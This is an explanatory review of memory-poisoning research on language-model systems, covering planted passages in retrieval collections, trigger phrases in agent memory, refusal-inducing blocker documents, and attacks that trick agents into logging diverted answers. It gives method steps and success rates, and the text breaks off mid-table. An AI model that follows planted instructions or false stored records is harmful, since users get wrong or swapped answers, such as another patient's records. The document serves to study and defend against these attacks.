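# Memory poisoning in language models that remember: can hostile or junk input corrupt what they store?

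## What deployed language models store, and what it means to poison it

A language model is a program that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more text one token at a time. Its output depends on that text and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually freeze the weights before release. A frozen model retains nothing from a conversation, so every user gets the same program.

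A chat product appears to remember a conversation because the application keeps a transcript and sends all of it to the model with every new message. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells developers to send the full history each time. The earlier replies in that history need not come from Anthropic's model, since developers can write them themselves. Both companies also offer to store the transcript on their own servers, though Anthropic does so only in a beta feature whose threads expire five minutes after the last request. Even then, the model receives the old text as input. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that one request can use, so a history that exceeds it has to lose some of its content.

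A product that needs to remember its user after six months must therefore store that information somewhere else. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts memory by where it is held: in discrete readable units, in the model's parameters, or in its internal hidden states. In deployed systems these correspond roughly to a text store, to weights or an adapter, and to a recurrent state. The survey would not count a recurrent state as "agent memory", because it does not normally carry over from task to task. This distinction matters little to an attacker, since a hostile passage early in a long document can alter the state and so change how the model interprets the rest.

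### Text stores

A text store holds readable records outside the model, such as documents, notes about a user and logs of past tasks. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for a memory architecture, gives the example of a note that a user "prefers code examples over prose explanations". The user can read, correct or delete such a note, and an engineer can check which notes the model had in its context when it gave a bad answer.

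Systems differ in who writes to the store. In classical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), people maintain a collection of documents, and software looks up the relevant ones and pastes them into the request. The model only reads them. An agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps, instead accumulates memory from its own activity. Hu and colleagues concede that the boundary between RAG and agent memory has blurred.

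Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which agents write to long-term memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing policy in its system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), often one as vague as saving whatever seems important. It may summarize a long history when the context window fills up or the session ends. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only an explicit instruction specifies what to store. In the other three cases, the model decides what is worth keeping, from a context that mixes the user's words with web pages, emails and tool outputs. Dash and colleagues see no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking an entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and who vouched for it.

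ChatGPT's memory has come to depend less on what the user explicitly asks it to save. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the memory feature of April 2024 relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that goes through past chats and synthesises notes from them, and in 2026 it built a new memory system on top of that process. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, lists past chats, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Other people write much of the text in an inbox, so memories may now draw on material the user didn't write.

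These records can last a long time. OpenAI speaks of "multi-year time horizons", and deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. Notes about a user normally serve one account, but a company's document collection may serve all its staff or customers, which makes a single false document much more valuable to whoever plants it.

### Recurrent states

Most language models rely on attention, which keeps an entry for every token so that the model can look back at each of them. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size set of numbers. It compresses the whole history into that set and overwrites it at every token, as *FrontierReplay* (2026) describes. This saves a lot of hardware memory but makes the past hard to recover. An operator who wants an earlier state back must have saved a copy of it. *HiState* (2026) notes that such a copy summarises everything up to its position and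 cannot yield the state at any earlier position.

The best-known design of this type is *Mamba* (2023), which lets the current input influence what the state retains. Its gate can ignore the incoming token or reset the state, according to *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024). Current models use such layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents models with many Mamba-2 layers and only a few attention layers. NVIDIA kept the hybrid design in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), whose intended uses include long-running agents. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) lists Qwen-3.5 as another model with recurrent layers. Because these hybrids keep some attention layers, they may still be able to retrieve a detail that the recurrent state has lost.

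Everyone whose words appear in the input writes to the state, because every token passes through it. But each request or conversation has its own state, and that state is temporary. Mamba's state starts from zero for each input, and *MAPLE* notes that hidden states typically disappear when the session ends. Prefix caching is a partial exception, because a server saves the state after a common opening, such as a long system prompt, and reuses it for other requests that begin with the same tokens. This should not spread poison between users, since the saved state depends only on the shared tokens and a later request would have computed the same numbers. Poison in the shared opening would reach every request that begins with it, with or without caching.

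### Weights and adapters

A system can also keep what it learns in the model's weights, or in an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be trained while the main model stays fixed. The developer decides when to train, but users may supply the material. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the relevant setting is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise or education workspaces. Changes from such training affect every user of the new model and last until the developer retrains or replaces the model, which can take months.

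Test-time learning works on a much shorter timescale. The system changes some of its weights during use, based on the current input, and the operator may discard the change after that input, after the session or not at all. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists designs of this kind, including MemoryLLM, whose fixed-size memory pool updates itself. An adapter may likewise belong to one user or serve a whole profession.

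*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of multimodal agents, points out that memory in weights or hidden states is harder than text to inspect, edit and trace back to particular observations. A user who finds a false note can delete it in seconds, but finding the conversation that shifted a weight is a research problem. The survey also describes MemVerse, a system that periodically distils selected knowledge from a text store into a separate memory model. In a design like that, a false note could pass into the weights, and deleting the note afterwards would not reverse the change to them.

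### The cycle of writing, retrieval and use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of documents that plant false memories about a user, set out the working of a text store in two lines. Let M be the memory and W the procedure that decides what to write. After an input,

M' = M ∪ W(input, M).

In a later session a retrieval procedure R selects from the enlarged memory, and the model G answers from the new input together with whatever R returned:

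answer = G(new input, R(new input, M')).

The attacker in their study controls only part of the input in the first line, such as a web page the user asks the assistant to summarise. He cannot read the memory and is absent from the later session. For the attack to work, W has to store the false item, R has to retrieve it, and G has to act on it.

The union sign is a simplification because it only adds entries. Hu and colleagues separate forming new entries from a further step that merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries that seem useless, and an attacker may exploit that step too. The notation also fits recurrent states and weights only loosely. Updating them changes existing numbers, and there is no separate retrieval step because the memory is used in every computation that runs through it.

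In many systems, R chooses records by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the question's embedding with each record's, commonly by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With invented embeddings of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a record at (0.6, 0.8) and of 0 to a record at (−0.6, 0.8). The system then gives the model the K most similar records, where K is a small number set by the developer. Cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a record is true or where it came from, so a false record on the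 right topic scores as well as a true one, and an attacker who can guess the likely questions can word a record to resemble them.

Other systems use a separate model to pick the relevant records. Still others place every stored memory in the context, which guarantees retrieval as long as the memories fit.

Three rates follow from the cycle. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the system stores the poison. The retrieval rate is the share of stored poison that comes back in a later session, and the use rate is the share of retrieved poison that changes behaviour. Take some invented numbers. Out of 100 attempts the system stores 90, later retrieves half of those, which is 45, and acts on 40 per cent of them, which is 18. The success rate from end to end is

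0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

A perfect write rate would raise this only to 0.20. If retrieval fell to 0.05 because the user rarely brings up the subject of the false record, the result would be 0.018 with the write rate still at 0.9, so a high write rate does not by itself make the result high.

Multiplying the rates is exact only if each rate refers to the items that survived the stage before. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately, partly to get enough cases to study from models that rarely stored the poison, and therefore also report coupled end-to-end rates. If the items that are easiest to write were also the hardest to retrieve, a product of separate averages would overstate the danger. However, the 0.18 figure covers only one later session, and a stored record can take effect in any later session. With the same invented rates, and if sessions were independent, the chance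 that the poison had taken effect at least once after ten sessions would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.80.

Poison can also span several records. *MemPoison* (2026), which examines how memory fails at different stages, describes fragments that each look plausible and do harm only when the system retrieves them together. It also describes records that lie dormant until an ordinary event triggers them. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) compared five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* and found that the rates vary with the system too.

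### What counts as poisoning

Memory poisoning means causing a system to store false or harmful content that later changes its behaviour. The most similar attack is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the context, so the attacker has to get it there in every session, whereas memory poisoning requires just one successful write, as Dash and colleagues stress. The two often occur together, since an attacker can inject an instruction to remember something. But memory can also be poisoned without any instruction, when the system stores a fabricated fact that reads like useful background.

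Poisoning the original training data happens before deployment. An attacker slips material into the corpus used to build the model, and the result affects every user. Memory poisoning targets a system already in use, through the channels by which it takes in new material. The distinction is less clear when a developer retrains on users' conversations, because those conversations then become training data.

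Memories can also go wrong without an attack. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked for dinner in Singapore and still gets suggestions for Singapore after returning home to California. A different paper also titled *MemPoison* (2026) planted false records in agents' memories and ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue. Accuracy dropped from 0.93 to 0.81 when the system consolidated its records. *MemPoison* attributes this mainly to the model's own summarising, which can merge related details or add unsupported ones. Because the memory also held planted records, the drop does not measure accidental error alone, but it is large enough that a test of poisoning needs a comparison run without an attacker.

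Poisoning can do three kinds of damage. An attacker may plant something false, such as a claim that the user always buys a certain brand, or erase something true, such as an allergy or a security rule. The memory may also get worse in general, so that answers lose accuracy across many subjects without any particular lie being the cause. Planting is measured by how often the false item determines an answer, erasure by how often the system still recalls the true item, and general decline by how well the system does on unrelated tasks. How easily each kind of damage occurs depends on the type of memory. It is easy to plant false items in a text store that only adds records, but a true record is lost only if the system merges or deletes it, or if other records push it out of the top K. A recurrent state has a fixed size, so new content can displace old content stored in the same numbers.

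A designed payload is content that someone has written to produce a chosen effect. Junk input is low-quality, irrelevant or random material with no designed payload, whether or not anyone sends it on purpose. Junk is very unlikely to make an assistant recommend a particular brand, but it may well erase or degrade what a memory stores, especially through flooding, which means sending a large volume of input to fill, dilute or overwrite the memory. Some designs may even store junk more strongly than other input, because they store most strongly what the memory predicted worst, and random text is hard to predict. Volume can also help a payload. Dash and colleagues observe that agents treat repetition as a sign of importance when they compress their history, so a false claim that appears in several documents is more likely to enter the summary than one that appears once.

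## False passages in a document collection

Adding a false passage to a document collection can be easy. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, and an employee can save a file in the company's internal library. Getting the passage retrieved is harder, because it has to rank above millions of genuine ones to get one of the few places in the model's context. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a handful of planted passages are retrieved and change the model's answer.

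Their attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer to it. In the paper's running example the question is who heads OpenAI, and the answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add passages, but he cannot read the collection or query the model that uses it. Let M again be the memory (here the collection), R the retrieval procedure and G the model. For a question Q and a wrong answer A, a planted passage P should satisfy

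P ∈ R(Q, M ∪ {P}) and G(Q, {P}) = A.

The left-hand formula is the retrieval condition, which requires the system to select P when someone asks Q. The right-hand formula is the generation condition, which requires the model to give the attacker's answer when P is the only passage it has. The generation condition is a simplification, because the real context may also contain genuine passages, and these can stop the model from giving the answer it would give with P alone.

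The conditions can conflict, because the passage that best matches a question is a copy of the question, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted passage from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the falsehood in ordinary prose. A language model writes the false statement, taking two or three attempts on average. In the white-box version of the attack, the attacker has the embedding model's weights and can use them to tune the wording. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the embedding model, but this made little difference.

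### Results in large collections

The experiments used 100 factual questions from each of three public benchmarks. Natural Questions and HotpotQA come with passages from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO with web pages from Microsoft's Bing. The system gave the model the five passages closest to the question. Zou and colleagues planted five false passages per question, enough to take all five places. They counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained the attacker's answer. The table shows the black-box results for eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna.

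| Collection | Genuine passages | Planted share of the top five | Success rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 89–96% |

For one question in the smallest collection, the attack planted about two passages per million. In a further test on a full copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, the black-box attack still succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of the questions. Zou and colleagues released a first version of the work in February 2024, and the models date from that period or earlier. The percentages are therefore out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on any one model.

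Variants that satisfied only one condition mostly failed. On Natural Questions, texts containing only the question took every place in the list of retrieved texts, but the model gave the attacker's answer in only 3 per cent of cases. Strings of meaningless characters tuned for retrieval took 99 per cent of the places and succeeded in 1 per cent of cases. The false statement without the part that matches the question took 48 per cent of the places and succeeded in 69 per cent of cases. On HotpotQA it did as well as the full attack, taking 99 per cent of the places and succeeding in 100 per cent of cases. A mistaken article on the exact subject of a question might therefore do the same damage without any attacker.

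The attack can work even when the user's wording differs from what the attacker expected. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions before retrieval, black-box success fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS MARCO. More elaborate systems lowered it further. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved passages before relying on them, still gave the attacker's answer in 73 to 87 per cent of cases, and an agent that searched in several steps did so in 52 to 72 per cent. Other users would have noticed little, because 0.3 per cent of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted brought up a planted passage, and none of the answers changed.

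In these tests the researchers put the passages straight into the collection, so they assumed a write rate of 1. They did not measure how long a planted passage would survive in a real collection. Wikipedia's editors may undo a false edit within minutes, but if an operator copies the page before then, the false edit stays in that copy until the operator makes a new one.

### Why five passages suffice and random junk does not

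An idealised calculation explains why the size of the collection matters so little. Take embeddings of 768 numbers, a common length, and suppose that unrelated texts point in random directions. Their cosine similarity to a query then averages 0, with a standard deviation of

1/√768 ≈ 0.036.

Suppose the true record scores 0.80, about 22 standard deviations above that average. The best of a million random records would typically score about 0.18, and the best of 21 million, as many as in the Wikipedia test, would score about 0.20. The chance that a given random record reaches 0.80 is far below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so no realistic quantity of random text would push the true record out of first place.

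Five records written to score between 0.81 and 0.85 would take all five places, pushing the true record down to sixth, where the model would never see it. This depends on K, the length of the list, and on how many genuine records outscore the planted ones, not on the number of low-scoring records in the collection. That fits the results on the Natural Questions items, where the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with 2.7 million passages and 95 per cent with 21 million. (Zou and colleagues ranked passages by the dot product, which also depends on the length of the vectors, but cosine similarity gave much the same rates.) When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, so that only about a tenth of the context was poison, black-box success on HotpotQA fell from 99 to 41 per cent.

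Real embeddings are less evenly spread than random directions. Texts in the same language or on the same subject share features, so even unrelated ones often score well above 0. Some texts also lie close to an unusually large number of queries, which researchers call hubness. According to *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024), an attacker can exploit hubness to construct documents that are retrieved for many different questions.

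Junk on the right subject is therefore more dangerous than random text. Hundreds of near-identical posts about a product may all resemble a question about that product and crowd out the one post with the correct answer. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, texts that only repeated the question took every place in the list. They almost never produced the attacker's answer, but they left the model without any useful passage. The comparison does not include the number of correct answers lost, so it does not measure the harm from crowding alone.

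### A single planted passage

When all five passages in the model's list are planted, the model has no evidence against them. An attacker who gets only one passage into the list has a harder task. To test how much harder, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran PoisonedRAG's passages on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, again with a list of five and with Llama-3-8B as the main answering model. With five planted passages, 96 of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's answer, which agrees with the older results. The number fell to 60 when only one passage was planted.

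Even 60 is probably too high, because the string test counts a reply as a success even if it quotes the planted claim in order to reject it. The test also counts matches unrelated to the poison. Dahal and Xiong's figures imply that at least 13 of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's string before anyone planted a passage. When Dahal and Xiong had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer or merely mentioned it, the single passage succeeded in 35 cases on HotpotQA, with 9 more uncertain. On Natural Questions the count fell from 64 to 42.

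This does not overturn the earlier rates, because Zou and colleagues compared their string test with human judgement on Natural Questions and the two differed by at most 8 percentage points. The gap was probably smaller because their model was given almost nothing except planted passages, so it was less likely to mention the false answer without adopting it. The scoring method matters most when true and false passages appear together, which is also more realistic for an attacker with limited access. Even in that case, one false passage among five misled a small model on more than a third of the questions.

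*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that inserts only one text per question, and reports that it outperforms earlier attacks. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the models tested as GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) uses the same benchmarks as PoisonedRAG, but its main experiment indexes only the genuine passages that belong to the 100 sampled questions. For Natural Questions, that is 115 to 127 of 2,681,468 passages, or little more than one per question. A planted text then competes with about one passage that supports the correct answer, whereas the full collection may hold several. Success rates from such a small index are weak evidence about large ones, and Zou and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia is still the harder test of scale.

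The models used in these newer studies are also behind the frontier of late 2026. The largest that Dahal and Xiong used was Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024. A stronger model may be better at noticing that one passage contradicts the other four, but that does not help when all five agree and the question is about something it could not have learned in training, such as a company's internal rules.

### Triggers in an agent's memory

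PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to foresee the question. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement by tying the planted records to a trigger, a short phrase that causes the agent to retrieve them whatever else the request contains. They attacked three agents: one that plans driving manoeuvres, one that answers questions and one that works with health records. Each agent retrieves past cases or passages similar to the current request and uses them to guide its actions.

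An automated search looks for a trigger phrase that moves the embeddings of all requests containing it close together and away from the clusters of ordinary requests. The planted records contain the same phrase, so their embeddings lie in the same otherwise empty region and are the nearest neighbours of any triggered request. In terms of the worked example, the trigger raises the scores of the planted records and lowers those of the genuine ones. The search also selects for phrases that are readable and lead the agent to the harmful action. Requests without the trigger still match genuine records, and accuracy on them fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average.

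The attack requires a good deal of access. The attacker must be able to write records into the memory, though a later attack called MINJA avoids this requirement by using ordinary requests to the agent. He also needs the embedding model's weights while he searches for the trigger, although a trigger found on one embedding model often worked on others, including one that OpenAI offers only as a service. The trigger must also appear in the request. A user is unlikely to type it by chance, so the attacker has to send the request himself, perhaps to an agent that serves many people, or slip the phrase into text that a user passes on. Small changes to the phrase can weaken it. Inserting three random letters cut the retrieval rate for the driving agent from 80.0 to 46.9 per cent.

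*AgentPoison*'s abstract claims an average success rate above 80 per cent on each agent, with less than 0.1 per cent of the memory poisoned. The poison rate holds for the driving agent (20 planted records against about 23,000 genuine ones) and the question-answering agent (4 against 10,000), but it was about 0.3 per cent for the health agent (2 against about 700). The claimed success rate matches only the results for retrieval, where success meant that every record the agent retrieved was a planted one. This happened in 81.2 per cent of tests on average, and in about 64 per cent for the question-answering agent. This strict criterion matters for defences that process each retrieved passage separately and aggregate the results, because they need some genuine passages.

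When retrieval succeeded, the agent chose the attacker's action in 59.4 per cent of tests. From end to end, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 62.6 per cent, which is more than the two stages together would give:

0.812 × 0.594 ≈ 0.48.

Lists that contained only some planted records may account for part of the difference, but ordinary mistakes probably account for more. In one configuration of the question-answering agent, an older attack called BadChain filled the list with planted records in 1.2 per cent of tests and never produced the target action in those cases, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1 per cent. Without any attack, the same agent answered 51.0 per cent of the questions correctly. AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate in that configuration was 72.5 per cent, so its own contribution may be closer to 27 points, the difference between the two attacks' rates. The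 agents ran on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes that could be counted as successful attacks.

### Documents that make the system decline

An attacker may only want to stop the system from answering. For example, a business owner might want an assistant to stop summarising bad reviews. Shafran and colleagues call this jamming, and they achieved it with a single planted document, the blocker. Like a PoisonedRAG passage, the blocker has one part that matches the query. The other part is a string of tokens altered by an automated search, which at each step keeps the change that brings the system's reply closest to a refusal.

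Shafran and colleagues tested six open models on queries from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, again with five documents in the list. The system retrieved the blocker for its query more than 97 per cent of the time and never for any other test query. Depending on the model and the setting, the system failed to answer 28 to 73 per cent of the queries that it had answered before. The genuine documents mostly remained in the list, and the researchers checked that losing one of them to the blocker did not explain the effect, so the blocker's content must have caused the refusals. Jamming can therefore stop a system from using true records that are still stored and mostly still retrieved.

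The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the embedding model or the language model, but must know the exact query, edit the document repeatedly and observe the system's replies. The search took an average of 160 rounds of 32 changes each, or about 5,000 queries per blocker. In a live system, the attacker would also have to wait for the operator to index the edited document before each try. A blocker made for one of the six models worked on another at most 19 per cent of the time. The evidence on larger commercial models of 2024 is thin, because Shafran and colleagues optimised blockers for only ten queries per model. They jammed three of the ten on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini-1.5-flash.

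A plain instruction to refuse, planted in the document, requires no search. Its success rate ranged from under 10 to 90 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of refusal, but it works only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text. The optimised blockers contain no instruction and instead exploit the model's tendency to refuse when information seems insufficient or unsafe. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on an established safety benchmark were more vulnerable to these blockers. Users may also be slow to suspect an attack, because models often refuse for ordinary reasons and a refusal, unlike a false answer, contains no claim they can check against another source.

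## False records in an agent's log of past tasks

An agent can improve without retraining if it keeps a log of the tasks it has done. Each record pairs a request with what the agent did, such as the reasoning it wrote or the code it ran. For each new request, the system finds the most similar old ones and puts their records in the context as worked examples, which the model tends to imitate. EHRAgent, for instance, answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing database code. When someone asks about a patient's weight, a saved answer about another patient's weight shows it which tables to search.

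*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that, unlike AgentPoison, doesn't need write access. The attacker only sends requests and reads the replies, as any user can, and the agent writes the false records itself.

The attack can harm other users only if they share a log with the attacker or the attacker can pose as them. Sharing is plausible in a hospital, where one doctor's solved query can help another doctor, but less plausible in consumer products. Dong and colleagues point out that companies such as Waymo and OpenAI collect user feedback to improve their systems, but that is very different from placing one customer's records in another's context.

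### How the agent comes to write false records

The attacker picks a victim term v, such as a patient's number, and a target term t, such as another patient's number. When someone later asks about v, the agent should carry out the same task for t. Let q(v) be an ordinary question about v and S(t) the steps that answer the same question about t. The attacker wants the log to contain records of the form

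(q(v), [b, S(t)]),

where b is a bridging statement that gives a reason for moving from v to t. In the health-record tests it was a claim that the first patient's data now sat under the second patient's number. Without b, the record would show an unexplained jump from one patient to another, which the model would be less likely to repeat.

Only the agent can write the second half of the record, so the attacker begins with an ordinary question and adds text that argues for the substitution. If the agent accepts the argument, it states the bridge in its own words and answers about t, and the system logs the exchange. This first record is not very useful to the attacker, because the added text makes its question unlike anything a normal user would ask. The attacker then repeats the question several times, with less of the argument each time. The system retrieves the earlier records as examples,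 and they lead the agent to make the same substitution with weaker prompting. In the last round, the attacker sends the question without any added text, and the system logs a normal question with a diverted answer.

One part of this record gets it retrieved and the other misleads the model, as with PoisonedRAG's two-part passages. In a test on three pairs of drugs, Dong and colleagues found that the attack usually succeeded even without the gradual shortening. Leaving it out lowered the write rate from 93.3 to 75.6 per cent, but attack success fell only from 87.8 to 82.2 per cent.

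### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues attacked three agents: EHRAgent, on the hospital databases MIMIC-III and eICU; RAP, a shopping agent, in a simulated shop with 1.18 million Amazon products; and an agent they built to answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They tested nine pairs of victim and target on each combination of agent, model and dataset. For each pair, the attacker asked 15 different questions, mixed at random with 50 harmless requests from other users (for the exam agent, 10 questions and 30 harmless requests). The researchers then asked 30 new questions containing the victim term, or 10 for the exam agent.

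The write rate in the table is the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the diverted steps. Attack success is the share of later questions the agent answered with those steps. This measure combines retrieving the false records and using them, which Dong and colleagues did not measure separately.

| Task and substitution | Model | Write rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
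| MIMIC-III, one patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| eICU, one drug for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, one product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, one product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, wrong answer letter | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, wrong answer letter | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2 per cent for writing and 76.8 per cent for attack success. Attack success ranged from 30 to 100 per cent across individual pairs, and repeated runs on the same pair gave similar results, so some substitutions are much easier to plant than others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 and the newest model tested, followed the planted records on the exam questions more than 90 per cent of the time. Greater capability did not protect the agents in these tests. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4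 in the shop, perhaps because it imitates examples more faithfully. Dong and colleagues did not test any model close to the frontier of late 2026.

Some of the attacks counted in these percentages would do much more harm than others. In the exam test, the attack moved the answer four letters along the alphabet, so that B became F. Any user would notice this, because F is not one of the options. But a reply with another patient's weight or prescriptions looks normal unless the clinician reads the agent's working, where the bridging statement appears.

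Users with unrelated requests would have noticed little. Their average success changed by at most 1.5 percentage points on health records and shopping. It fell by 10 points on the exam questions, though each pair was tested on only ten questions. It also fell by 4.4 points when the agent retrieved eight examples instead of five. The shopping agent saves only tasks that the user marks as satisfactory, but the attacker can approve the tasks he submits himself.

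Two features of the set-up favoured the attacker. First, the system kept the records from the intermediate rounds. On MIMIC-III, each of the 15 questions went through five rounds, so there were up to 75 malicious records against 54 legitimate ones. Second, and more importantly, the harmless requests were all unrelated to the victim term, so when the victim's question arrived, the log held no other user's correctly solved task about the same patient.

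### When the log already holds legitimate records

Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless requests, testing three pairs per dataset. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9 per cent with 25 harmless requests to 31.1 per cent with 100. On eICU it fell from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent, and in the shop it barely changed. They suggest that success fell more on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and vary little between patients, so a record about another patient's weight can resemble a question about the victim's weight more closely than a planted record about the victim's blood test does.

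*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) re-tested MINJA, which had reported success rates of over 95 per cent for writing to the log and over 70 per cent for the attack itself. The re-test went further by putting correct records about the victim in the log, and the paper also tried two defences. The tests used one pair of patients, one question about the length of a stay in intensive care, and 50 wordings of the attacker's argument. The agent retrieved three records. With an empty log, the attack worked in 62 per cent of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

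They then put six legitimate records in the log before the attack. Four were general health queries, and two were correctly solved questions about the victim. Attack success dropped to 6.67 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. The two records about the victim could take two of the three places, leaving at most one for the poison.

The injection rate that Sunil and colleagues report is not comparable with the write rate in the table above. For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 100 to 26.67 per cent, and their explanation is that the planted records no longer reached the context of the later question, which describes a retrieval rate. If so, the share of retrieved poison that changed the answer was

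0.0667 / 0.2667 ≈ 0.25,

against 0.62 with the empty log. The legitimate records would then have worked at both stages, by crowding the poison out and by giving the model a correct example to follow when the poison got in. On Llama the injection rate stayed near 100 per cent, so there the second effect must account for the whole drop, unless the rate means something else for that model.

Retrieving more records helped the attacker. The log held six legitimate records and four planted ones. When the agent retrieved five records instead of three, attack success rose from 6 to 20 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and from 0 to 13 per cent on Llama. With ten, enough to cover the whole log, it reached 38 and 27 per cent. Retrieving more passages had hurt the attacker in PoisonedRAG, where the planted passages ranked first, but here the genuine records ranked first.

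Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. This is too optimistic because, as with document collections, the size of the store matters less than the number of good records that resemble the question. Even a very large log has no earlier records about a patient admitted yesterday, so a false record about him would have no good ones to compete with.

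The re-test also used a weak attacker, who made two attempts, or four in a later run that did little better. All of them still contained part of his argument. The system ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so every leftover phrase pushed his records down the list. Dong and colleagues' attacker had dozens of attempts and finished with the question alone. The evidence is also thin, and the number of runs is unclear. With 50 runs, every rate would be a multiple of 2 per cent, so figures such as 6.67 and 52.94 per cent must come from other numbers of runs.

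The two studies suggest that MINJA works well against subjects that other users have rarely asked about and poorly against subjects with several correct records. Nobody has tested it on a log from months of real use. Neither study measured how long the planted records keep working, because the test questions came right after the attack.

### Records that look harmless

MINJA's records contain a visible falsehood, the bridging statement, which a reviewer or a filter might catch. *MemIncept*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, aims to work without one. According to *MemIncept*, the records planted by earlier attacks either worked but looked malicious, or looked innocent but changed little. Its attacker sends a set of ordinary-looking requests whose records bias the agent only in combination. The attacker finds these requests with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly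 alters them and keeps the best versions. The search favors sets whose records together lead the agent to the chosen outcome and are close enough in meaning to the victim's likely requests that the system retrieves them.

As a hypothetical example, a purchasing agent's log might contain five tasks in which it chose the same supplier, each time for a sensible reason such as fast delivery. None of the five records is false or suspicious, but together they may lead the agent to choose that supplier by default. According to the abstract, such sets of records succeed about as often as openly malicious records and far more often than single innocent-looking ones. If that holds up, checking records one at a time will miss this kind of poison. But the attacker needs the agent to retrieve several of the planted records together, so correct records on the same subject should hinder this attack at least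 as much as they hindered MINJA.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) implants malicious records of supposedly successful tasks in an agent's memory, and the agent later imitates them as it would its own successes.

A student project at Stanford trained an attacker model to write false notes about a user's rent or salary into a finance assistant's memory. The assistant retrieved the notes in 96.5 per cent of 600 trials but gave the false value in only 8.8 per cent. The rate was 6.8 per cent when the assistant also saw some entries from the user's account ledger and 10.7 per cent when it did not, so the ledger explains only a small part of the resistance. This was coursework with invented data and one small model, and it shows little more than that an assistant can retrieve false notes often but rarely use them.

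### Errors that spread without an attacker

If agents copy whatever records they retrieve, their own mistakes should spread in the same way. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent answered 2,392 questions about health records, a driving agent planned a path for 2,000 traffic scenes, and a third agent classified 1,200 samples of network traffic by type of attack. Each started with 100 to 180 example records and then followed one of four rules for saving new ones: save nothing, save every task, save only the tasks a language model judged successful, or save only those that passed a check against the known right answer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

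| Agent | Saves nothing new | Saves everything | Model judges | Checked against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.89% | 13.04% | 31.35% | 38.86% |
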